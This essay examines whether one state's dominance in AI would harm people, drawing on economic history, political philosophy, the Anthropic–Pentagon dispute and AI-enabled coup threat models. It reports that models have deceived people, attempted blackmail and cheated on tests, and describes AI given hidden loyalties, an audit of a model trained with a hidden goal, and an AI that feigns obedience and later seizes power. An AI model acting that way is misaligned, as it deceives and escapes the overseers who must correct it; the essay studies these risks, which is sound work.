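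There is some evidence that autocrats harm their economies more often than they help them. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, examined 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. Autocrats whose countries grew unusually fast were no more common than chance would predict, but those whose countries grew unusually slowly were clearly more common. The successful ones mostly seem to have taken over during a boom, since growth was no faster in the five or ten years after they took power than before, whereas growth fell after the bad ones took over. Selectorate theory would predict cases like that of Mobutu, who ruled what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 1965 to 1997. Income per head fell by at least half under him, while he amassed about $5 billion.

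Choosing the ruler carefully, as someone who believes in benevolent autocrats might suggest, is hard. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate how much about 650 leaders, each in office for at least three years, had contributed to growth. They could not distinguish the contribution of 93 per cent of these leaders from zero.

Growth outside established democracies typically swings by about five points a year for reasons unrelated to the leader. Easterly and Pennings therefore attribute to the leader, on average, only about 0.17 points of each extra point of growth during the leader's time in office. If a country grew six points faster than expected, its president would get credit for about one. The leader with the largest clearly positive effect was Seretse Khama of Botswana, who had to win regular elections.

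Easterly and Pennings also found that the quality of leaders varied more in autocracies than in established democracies, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. That makes Jones and Olken's contrast between the two systems less certain, but good autocrats remain just as hard to identify. Easterly and Pennings had each leader's whole record, whereas anyone deciding whom to trust with AI dominance would have to judge in advance, from how people behaved when others could still stop them.

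### A famine with enough grain

A ruler who means well can still make terrible mistakes. In China's Great Famine, the system for collecting grain could have starved people even if local officials had not exaggerated their harvests. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) calculate that the countryside kept about 2,300 calories per person a day from the 1959 harvest. That was almost three times what they estimate people needed to survive, so the food must have been distributed very unevenly. More people died in the provinces that grew more food per head.

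The government set each region's grain quota in advance, using harvest figures that were usually at least two years old. It planned to leave people enough to live and work on and to take the rest, so it took a larger share from fertile regions. It collected the quota regardless of the actual harvest. Meng and colleagues give an example with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. The government expects one bad harvest in five, so it plans on an average of 240 tons from region A and 163 from region B, and aims to leave each of the three places with 134 tons.

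| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Bad harvest, down by a fifth | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Taken (−) or supplied (+) by the government | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Food left after a normal harvest | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Food left after a bad harvest | 94 | 107 | 134 |

Even the bad harvest totals 336 tons, more than the 300 tons needed to feed everyone. Region A goes hungry although it grew the most, because its harvest fell furthest below the plan. A government that adjusted its quotas after the harvest could have fed everyone. Meng and colleagues attribute 32 to 43 per cent of the famine's deaths to the inflexible quota system.

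About seven people in Beijing made nearly all the decisions about quotas, and Mao cut their meetings from twice a week to six times a year. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned them of a possible famine. They did not lower the quotas, and Mao dismissed Peng that September. The government began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, when a large proportion of the victims had already died.

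Besides concentrated power, China's problems included poor roads, few telephones in the countryside and a shortage of statisticians, partly because the Party had purged many able officials. Fixed quotas also had a sensible purpose. Local leaders often hid part of the harvest, and a quota that ignored their reports gave them less reason to lie.

AI could remove some of these difficulties by measuring every field by satellite and recalculating the quotas daily. It is less clear that AI would help with a ruler who refuses to believe bad news, because Peng had already delivered that news. A dominant state could also impose the same mistake on many countries at once, leaving fewer places whose better results might expose it.

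### What power does to the people who have it

The most famous sentence about the dangers of power comes from the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* of 1887, an argument over whether historians should judge popes and kings, including those responsible for the Inquisition, by the same moral standards as other people. It began after the Catholic historian Lord Acton reviewed a history of the popes by Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman.

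Acton thought historians should presume wrongdoing by the powerful, if they presumed anything, because no court could punish rulers while they lived. The more power a ruler had, the stronger the presumption should be. He then wrote that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely". He was telling historians where to put the burden of proof, and he offered no measurements of how power affects rulers.

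The remark might imply that rulers get worse the longer they rule. If so, growth should improve more after the death of a long-serving ruler than after the death of a newer one, but Jones and Olken found no such pattern. However, growth is a poor measure of corruption, since a ruler can steal a great deal while the economy does well.

Historical records also can't easily show whether power corrupts people or corrupt people seek power. An experiment can separate the two by assigning power at random. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues did this in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), using a version of the dictator game, in which one player divides money and the others must accept the split. Some leaders had more followers than others, or more ways to divide the money. Leaders could earn more for themselves by reducing the total the group received.

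In a study of 478 participants, having more followers or more options made leaders more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. A second study followed 240 people over repeated decisions. Those who had scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

The sums in such games are small, the players are mostly strangers, and nobody has to worry about press coverage, rivals or their place in history. A leader with more options also has more ways to be selfish, so part of the result may be temptation rather than a change of character. *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (DeCelles et al., 2012) found that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to how they saw themselves, but less selfish if it mattered a lot. Laboratory evidence therefore supports Acton's claim that power "tends to corrupt" better than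 his claim that absolute power "corrupts absolutely", and we can infer little from it about presidents.

### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit objects to unchecked power even when its holder behaves perfectly. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers an enslaved person whose master is kind and never interferes. Pettit thinks this person is plainly unfree, because they can act only with the master's permission, so freedom must require more than the absence of interference. On his account, one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices at will, whether or not he ever does.

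Pettit's best argument is that if only actual or likely interference reduced freedom, a slave could become freer by charming the master into being lenient. The charm may get the slave better treatment, but the master still decides how the slave is treated.

Suppose the leading state gave every outsider $14,000 a year and excellent medical care, and left them alone. On Pettit's view they would still be unfree, since the state could stop the payments or start giving orders whenever it liked. They would have good reason to be careful about what they said in public. Pettit thinks even a strong state does not dominate its citizens if they share control of it on equal terms. A dominant democracy could meet that condition for its own citizens while giving outsiders no share of control, however generous it was to them.

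A welfarist, who counts only how well people's lives go, can reject all this. If the state never uses its power and nobody worries about it, people's lives go just as they would if the state had no such power, so it is hard to say who has been harmed. People at another's mercy usually become fearful and servile, but a welfarist can count that as a loss of welfare like any other, and it shrinks as the ruler becomes more reliable.

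Thomas Simpson makes a different objection in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). Any large enough group of your neighbours could band together and interfere with you, so if the mere ability to interfere took away freedom, nobody could be free. The natural reply is that domination comes in degrees. Millions of neighbours would find it much harder to act together than one government would, and AI dominance would be an extreme case of domination.

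Many people would turn down a comfortable life as somebody's permanent dependant, which suggests that they care about more than welfare. But we can't infer from this how much income or safety it would be reasonable to give up to avoid dependence. A family that has lost a child to malaria, for example, might well accept the dominant state's terms.

### The case for strong authority

People also suffer when nobody has enough power. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that freedom survives only where the state and society are both strong. If the state is too weak, people live with feuds and warlords, or under rigid customs that keep the peace by controlling everyone's behaviour. If society is too weak to restrain the state, the state becomes despotic. A country stays free only if its society gets better at controlling the state as the state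 becomes more capable.

This is a good argument against weak government, but concentrated power does not guarantee a capable government. Mao's state could take grain from villages all over China but could not count the harvest in time. Mobutu had almost unlimited power over a state that barely worked.

The argument is stronger between countries, where no government keeps order. A dominant state might stop wars that nobody can prevent now. But that state would be far too strong for world society to restrain, which would put it well outside the corridor.

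A small group can also act faster in an emergency. The Roman republic appointed dictators in a crisis, normally for no more than six months, and this worked for centuries before Sulla and Caesar ignored the limit. In 1961 China finally ended the famine by using up 30 million tons of grain reserves and importing food instead of exporting it. In early 2020 it suppressed Covid-19 within a few months by locking down whole cities, while many democracies hesitated.

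Making decisions quickly doesn't make them better. China kept its strict Covid controls long after most countries had relaxed theirs, then dropped them abruptly in December 2022. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao et al., 2023) estimated about 1.9 million extra deaths among people aged 30 and over in the next two months. If AI progress is fast, the world may need quick decisions. The Romans met that need by granting power for a limited time, but someone must be able to enforce the time limit, and nobody could enforce it against a state that held AI dominance.

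Finally, some countries with concentrated power have done very well. Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister from 1959 to 1990, turned Singapore from a poor port into a rich country with clean and capable government. Rizio and Skali describe a model by Acemoglu in which rule by big business owners can beat democracy for a time, because taxes are low and the owners are good at business. But the owners keep newcomers out, even once the newcomers would do better. Singapore hasn't obviously followed that path. It has always depended on foreign trade and investors who could leave, which may have kept its government in check. A dominant state would have less reason to fear investors leaving.

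### If bad rulers never fell

Until now every tyrant has died or lost power, and this has often given the country a chance to change course. In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2009) compared successful and failed attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004. When an assassin killed an autocrat, the country on average made lasting moves towards democracy.

AI dominance by one state might lead to lock-in, an arrangement of power that can no longer be undone. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar points out that Nazi Germany fell because other powers conquered it, and the Soviet Union fell partly because competing systems did better. A state that dominated the whole world would have no outside rivals to conquer or outperform it. Hadshar adds that several powers could also divide the world and have AI enforce the deal forever, though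 she is unsure whether this is technically possible.

An invented example shows how lock-in changes the odds. Suppose three rulers in ten are bad.

| What happens to rulers | Share of years under bad rulers | Chance that a bad ruler lasts for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Every ruler lasts 20 years | 30% | 0 |
| Bad rulers last 10 years and good ones 30 | 12.5% | 0 |
| The first ruler is locked in | either 0 or 100% | 30% |

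If death removes good and bad rulers equally, lock-in leaves the average outcome unchanged but makes the possible outcomes far more extreme. If people can get rid of bad rulers sooner, lock-in also makes the average worse, because it takes that ability away. Easterly and Pennings found a weak tendency for countries to change leaders more often when growth was poor. When growth was one percentage point lower, the chance that a country changed its leader that year was half a percentage point higher, although the change of leader may itself have hurt growth.

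The table also makes good rulers look better than it should, because it leaves out the possibility that they won't stay good. A ruler whose views were sensible in 2030 might have terrible ones by the standards of 2130, and nobody would be able to make the ruler change them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, in the same class as human extinction, because people could not learn from the mistake and try again. Lock-in would matter this much to ordinary people even if it lasted only a hundred years, because the regime would outlive nearly everyone alive when it began.

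Singapore is a counterexample to the claim that concentrated power always lowers welfare, and many people would be safer under a competent autocrat than in a civil war. By Pettit's argument, unchecked power always harms people in one sense, but the benefit could still outweigh that harm.

The claim that concentrated power is worse on average than a working government that people can remove is much better supported. Bad autocrats seem to be more common than good ones, and they are very hard to tell apart in advance. The evidence comes from rulers who needed soldiers and taxpayers, so it may understate the danger if AI allows coups without soldiers or frees governments from depending on people's work. Concentrated power can be worse on average without every holder being equally bad, so outsiders could still have reason to prefer one dominant state to another. But if a dominant state could make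 its position permanent, they would have even more reason to want a leading state that somebody could still displace.

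## Would a democracy that dominated AI remain a democracy?

Leaders need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers and police officers were deliberately slow to obey, members of parliament climbed over the fence, and within three hours they had voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court, which later removed Yoon from office, said that the passivity of the soldiers and police had helped parliament to vote in time. A similar refusal helped protect American democracy in January 2021. Donald Trump, who had lost the presidential election, asked Georgia's chief election official to "find" 11,780 votes, and the official refused.

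The case for American dominance assumes that the United States would still be a democracy after it had won. But if obedient AI replaced the people who carry out the government's orders, few people would be left to refuse them. People in other countries would also lose if American democracy failed, since their hopes of generous treatment rest on American voters.

### How AI shrinks the winning coalition

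A president needs the support of about half the voters to win an election, but to stay in office after losing one, he needs a different winning coalition, with enough soldiers, police and officials to enforce his decision. Imagine a country with a revenue of 1,000,000 units a year where this takes 1,000 people, each with a 1 per cent chance of refusing. Now suppose AI takes over some of their jobs.

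| Share of the jobs done by AI | People still needed | Largest reward for each | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 90% | 100 | 10,000 | 37% |
| 99% | 10 | 100,000 | 90% |

The president can pay each helper more, and fewer people might refuse. The last column exaggerates the effect, because a coup can succeed despite some refusals and people do not decide independently. A soldier who sees others refuse is more likely to refuse too.

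In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, which kept the rest of the army from intervening. A plotter would therefore not need to automate a whole army. Once in power, he could replace even his closest allies with AI and would no longer have to bargain with anyone.

### Whom the AI would obey

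Davidson and his colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and can control robots able to replace soldiers. No such AI exists yet, but they identify three things that would make a coup more likely if it did.

AI could be openly loyal to the head of an institution. A president who commands the armed forces has a legitimate reason to want military AI to follow his orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army that feels threatened by a rival hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody has specified which takes priority, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders. Carefully written instructions would not solve this completely, because in a constitutional crisis the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is, and the AI would have to side with one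 of them.

Whoever builds an AI system might also give it a hidden loyalty, training it to serve them while it appears to serve the public. Forethought thinks the heads of AI companies are most likely to do this, since they could have AI carry out the training without any employee knowing. AI helps build its successors, so one compromised generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached the AI used by the army.

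Forethought says it would currently be very difficult to do this to a prominent model without anyone noticing. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the only team without access to the model's inner workings and training data failed. Outside auditors would therefore probably need much more access than companies usually give them, and they might still fail if the company's AI were far better than their own.

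The third danger is that only a few people have access to the most powerful AI. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI research sped up, a few months' lead could become a huge advantage. A president or chief executive might also demand an unrestricted version that nobody else could use. That person would have better advice on strategy, law and persuasion than any opponent.

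AI dominance would make this third danger worse. A leading state would have to stop its best technology from spreading, and the simplest way is to let very few people use it, at home as well as abroad. A government might also merge the leading companies into one secret national project. Forethought advises against this unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Several developers of similar ability could check one another's systems for hidden loyalties, but nobody outside a single project would know enough to check its systems. The secrecy that protects a country's lead could therefore make a coup there easier.

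### Erosion by an elected government

In a coup, a small group seizes power within days, usually by force. An elected government can also weaken democracy over several years, and each step may be legal. After 2010, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary rewrote the constitution, changed the election rules in its own favour and helped its allies take over much of the press, all without armed force.

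AI could speed this up long before anyone builds a robot army. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. Suppose an official needs one hour a year to review each American's public posts and records. Reviewing all 340 million people would take about 170,000 full-time officials, more than four times the FBI's workforce. If software could do it for 50 cents a person, the cost would be $170 million, less than 2 per cent of the FBI's budget. A government could then look for minor offences by its critics and ignore the same offences by its friends. AI could also replace the officials who might have objected to this or told a journalist.

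This makes gradual erosion a more likely danger than a coup over the next few years. Erosion requires less capable AI, and some people think it has already begun in the United States.

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, rates every country's democracy each year. Its *Democracy Report 2026* classed the United States as an electoral democracy rather than a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years. An electoral democracy still has reasonably free elections, but the limits on its government between elections are weaker. The American score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index fell by about a quarter during 2025, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st place out of 179. The checks on the president weakened most. V-Dem's ratings of American elections hardly changed, but the country held no national election that year.

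The index combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and the power of courts and parliament to restrain the government. V-Dem aims to have at least five experts answer each question about a country, such as whether the government obeys court rulings it dislikes. A statistical model then adjusts for differences in how strict and consistent the experts are.

Critics say that experts may all become gloomier at once, which such a model can't fully correct. The experts who rate the United States may also tend to dislike Trump. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng instead used measures that need less judgement, such as how often governments lose elections. They found little sign that democracy had declined worldwide over the previous decade. V-Dem researchers replied that these measures miss subtler damage, since a government can bully judges and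 newspapers for years before it rigs a vote.

Little and Meng wrote before Trump's second term and about the whole world, so their results don't show that V-Dem is wrong about the United States in 2025. Still, the size of the fall is uncertain. Freedom House, an American organisation that also rates countries, lowered its American score too but still rates the country as free. Opposition candidates can still win, as Democrats did in the November 2025 elections for governor in Virginia and New Jersey.

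### The limits that Amodei proposes

Amodei wants democracies to have the most powerful AI, so he has to address the fear that they will turn it on their own people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he proposes that democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like autocracies. He would therefore ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda.

Amodei does not think current law is enough. Recording conversations held in public may well be constitutional, and AI could let a government listen to all of them, which no government could do before. He would therefore support new laws on civil liberties, or even a constitutional amendment.

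He does not want to ban fully autonomous weapons, because a democracy might need them to defend itself. He worries about too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could use an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that parts of government other than the executive might have to oversee such weapons. If a president needed a court and a committee of parliament to approve an order, for example, that would partly restore the need for cooperation that is lost when drones replace soldiers.

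Amodei published the essay in January 2026, when his own company was already arguing with the US government over two similar limits.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts of what happened next that neither side disputed.

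In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on weapons that fight without human control and on surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control such weapons, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI could do.

WFMD, a local radio station, quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that the department had no interest in either of the forbidden uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon objected to a company setting the limits. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that other suppliers would never have a veto over the Pentagon. Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had expected officials to call it for permission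 whenever they needed an exception.

This is a serious argument about democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. Amodei himself lists AI companies among those that might misuse powerful AI. But Anthropic was not trying to stop the government from buying a different model, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

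On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin noted that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential to national security.

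Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during a six-month phase-out. Hegseth announced that no company that did business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Later that month, Lin's *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* noted that the government had never given this label to an American company.

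Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after Hegseth announced the decision. The memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

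A month later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government under the second law.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | an "adversary" | "any person" |
| Must they mean harm? | yes | no |
| Why the government acted | to punish Anthropic's criticism | because Anthropic refused a contract term |
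| Result | label unlawful, wider ban blocked | Pentagon may exclude Anthropic |

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court did not dispute Lin's view that the first law requires a bad motive. The majority held that under the second law it was enough that Claude might fail to do what the military needed. It cited Claude's earlier refusal to answer questions from researchers at a government agency. Lin had given that incident little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked quickly to fix the problem.

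The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority found no connection between the government's action and Anthropic's public statements on AI safety. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

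The case is still open. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but Lin's order blocks the wider ban.

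### Whether such limits hold

Anthropic's two limits on the Pentagon's use of AI did not last. They were only terms in a contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them or even see how the Pentagon used Claude. No one asked either court to make the Pentagon keep them, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Forethought had recommended that such contracts limit government use, partly because a government cannot change the terms on its own. That is true of a single contract, but a government can still punish the supplier or buy from a competitor.

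The appeals court's reasoning could also affect AI that is meant to refuse orders. Forethought wants military AI to refuse illegal commands, but the majority let the Pentagon exclude Claude partly because an AI that sometimes refuses is less predictable for its users. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the government may now be able to use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Hegseth asked only for lawful uses, so the ruling doesn't stop anyone from selling the Pentagon an AI that refuses unlawful ones. But the executive usually decides first what is lawful, and a court that disagrees may not rule until months later.

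The dispute also produced some evidence that democracy still works. A judge ruled against the president on a matter of national security, and the government obeyed her preliminary order for more than five months. Former judges, retired officers and employees of OpenAI and Google filed arguments in support of Anthropic. In China, a company that openly defied the army would have no independent court to go to.

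The latest agreement between the government and AI companies leaves open which side can limit the other. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to oversee their AI through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and no court could enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

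Outside auditors with enough access might make it harder for a chief executive to give an AI a hidden loyalty. But the promises concern what companies do, and they don't restrict the government's own use of AI for surveillance, propaganda or weapons. Trump also said he would choose who would oversee the accord. The accord therefore does little to prevent a president from misusing AI.

### What still stands in the way

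Many people doubt that anyone could take over the United States with AI, and they have good reasons. Courts can overrule the president. In December 2025, the Supreme Court refused to let Trump send National Guard troops into the Chicago area against the Illinois governor's wishes. State and local officials run American elections, so a president who wanted to falsify the result would have to deal with thousands of separate offices. Millions of people joined the "No Kings" protests against Trump in 2025.

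Courts are slow, however, and government actions can stay in force before they rule. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision while it considered the case, because it did not want to manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. Lawfare describes how other Trump administration actions could stay in force while judges considered whether they were legal. Courts also need people to enforce their rulings. The US marshals who do this for federal judges belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the president.

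State governments would be a stronger check on the federal government if they had good AI of their own. If only the federal government had the best models, its lawyers, investigators and campaign advisers could outclass everyone else's. Protesters would also have less power if a government no longer needed them to work or their neighbours to help police them.

Competition between AI companies makes it harder for one chief executive to get so far ahead that nobody can check the company's systems. But it didn't help Anthropic limit the government, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. Competing companies could restrain a president only if they all insisted on the same limits, or if the law required them to.

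The coup scenarios also assume that AI reliably does what its owner wants, but current systems don't. Amodei writes that developers have seen their models deceive people, attempt blackmail and cheat on tests. A plotter could hardly rehearse a coup in secret, and an AI that behaved oddly during the real one might expose him. This unreliability is a good reason to think that nobody could carry out such a coup today.

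AI's unreliability is a weaker reason for confidence about the future. Companies are working to make AI more dependable, and every success would also make it more useful to someone plotting a coup, unless the AI put the law above its owner. Forethought adds that a plotter might trust an AI that only seemed obedient. The coup might then succeed, and the AI might later take power for itself, which would be no better for ordinary people.

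### Safeguards proposed and safeguards in place

Forethought recommends that companies and governments agree on rules for using AI, build technical barriers that make the rules hard to break, and make sure that several independent groups have access to the best AI and know what it can do. Most of these protections either do not exist or could be removed by a determined president or chief executive.

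| Proposed safeguard | What the United States had at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI that refuses to help with a coup | Anthropic's published rules forbid Claude to help anyone seize illegitimate power, but they do not fully cover models for specialised uses |
| Contracts that limit government use | the Pentagon requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" |
| Independent audits for hidden loyalties | researchers have tested some methods, but no federal law requires audits |
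| Several suppliers of military AI | the Pentagon signed agreements with four companies in 2025 and has since excluded one |
| Limits on how many autonomous weapons one person commands | no federal law; a 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force, and the Pentagon can change it |
| Openness about unreleased models | California makes large developers report some risks from models they use internally, but its law does not mention coups |

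Some of Forethought's other proposals would make leaders depend on other people's cooperation again. Separate officers could each command a small group of robots, so that a president would have to persuade many of them. Or several people could have to approve an order before a large group of robots acted on it, with a court able to veto the order if it was unlawful. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens. Only human soldiers could then respond to an uprising, and they could refuse.

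A government in a close race would be tempted to drop these rules, because an army that needs six approvals may lose to one that needs a single order. A long lead over other countries would make the rules less risky to keep, which is a point in favour of American dominance. But a president with a long lead would also have fewer reasons to compromise with anyone at home. Whether he used that lead to build better safeguards would depend on how much power Congress, the courts and the voters still had.

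A law passed by Congress would be stronger than anything Anthropic could put in a contract. It would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and voters could remove the people who wrote it, which answers Hegseth's main objection. Congress is most likely to agree on such a law while neither party knows who will be president when AI can replace soldiers. Forethought likewise argues that leaders in general have reason to want protection from one another as long as none of them can be sure of being the one to seize power.

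## Would governments still serve people whose work they no longer needed?

A government could lose interest in most of its people even if the country kept its elections, courts and a law-abiding army. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that advanced AI would have this effect. The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse for their people than countries without them.

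### How the intelligence curse would work

Governments raise most of their money by taxing what people earn and what companies make from their work, so they gain when people become more productive. This gives them a reason to pay for schools and roads, run honest courts and let people start businesses. Companies have a similar reason to treat skilled staff well, who might otherwise leave for a competitor.

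If AI did the work better and more cheaply than people, companies would stop hiring, and the government would collect its money from AI companies and the firms that use their systems. Teaching a child would no longer bring in taxes 20 years later, while building a power station for a data centre soon would. States and companies would then stop investing in people because their income would come from AI instead of human work. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse. Many parents would still prefer a human teacher, but the government would have no financial reason to pay for one, and parents without wages couldn't afford one.

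AI dominance would make the change sharper, because the leading state could tax companies that earned money worldwide, much as an oil exporter relies on revenue from foreign customers.

Drago and Laine also say that governments look after people because people can vote leaders out or rise up against them. A government that earns nothing from voters' work still has to win their votes, so the loss of tax revenue doesn't by itself explain why a democracy would neglect its people.

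Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think voting has worked as well as it has partly because governments also depended on voters for taxes and to serve as soldiers and police. People who pay taxes tend to demand a say in how the government spends them, and soldiers and police could refuse orders. AI would make governments less dependent on people for both, and it might also help governments predict protests and stop them before they began.

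Officials and judges now apply the law with some discretion, and an ordinary person can usually find out roughly what it requires. If AI drafted the laws, interpreted them and decided cases, the law could become too complicated for anyone to use without their own AI. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing ones meant. Kulveit and colleagues expect some of this to look like good government, with less crime, less petty corruption and faster public services.

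They don't show how a government could close the schools and still win an election. They answer that companies that got rich from AI would use their money to influence policy and public opinion. That could happen, but this guess about politics is much less certain than the prediction about where tax revenue would come from.

### Wages once compute can do all the work

Drago and Laine expect that most people would eventually be unable to earn a living. The Yale economist Restrepo reaches a milder conclusion in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), using a mathematical model of an economy in which compute can do every kind of valuable work, including physical work through machines. He discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

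He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing food and energy. Other work, such as hospitality or live performance, is supplementary. As compute becomes plentiful, AI takes over at least part of every bottleneck. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, let Q be the amount of compute, H the compute it would take to replicate everything people do, and A the output from one unit of compute. Total output is then

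Y = A(Q + H)

and workers together earn AH. Their share of all income is H/(Q + H), which approaches zero as Q grows. The numbers below are invented, with H = 100 and A = 1.

| Compute (Q) | Total output | Total wages | Workers' share of income | Output lost if half of all workers stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 25% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 5% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.5% |

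Wages stay above zero because compute is never free, and a person who does a job saves the compute that AI would use to do it. But nobody will pay a worker more than that compute would cost. People who keep supplementary jobs earn even less than this limit, because otherwise AI would do those jobs too.

Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a few workers moved to a place without AI and produced things the old way, they would earn their old wages. An efficient economy would therefore employ them elsewhere only if their work there was worth at least as much. But this assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce things. If land and energy are scarce too, the workers would have to outbid data centres for them.

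The result also concerns wages as a whole, so a translator could lose most of her income as soon as AI learned the last task that only translators could do, while electricians earned more than ever. The industrial revolution eventually made workers much richer too, but British wages first stagnated for about 40 years while output per worker rose, according to *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026).

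If Restrepo is right, governments would keep some financial interest in people. Suppose wages make up 60 of a total income of 100, close to labour's present share in the United States, and the government taxes all income at 30 per cent. A school programme that costs 1 and raises wages by a tenth brings in 1.8 in extra tax. If total income grows to 10,000 while wages stay at 60, the programme still brings in 1.8, provided that schooling still makes people's work harder to replicate.

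But the government's revenue has grown from 30 to 3,000. The programme used to add 6 per cent to revenue and now adds 0.06 per cent, so a government could neglect schools and lose almost nothing. The last column of the table shows a similar loss of bargaining power. A general strike that would once have stopped the country would now cost it half of 1 per cent.

### What oil did to governments

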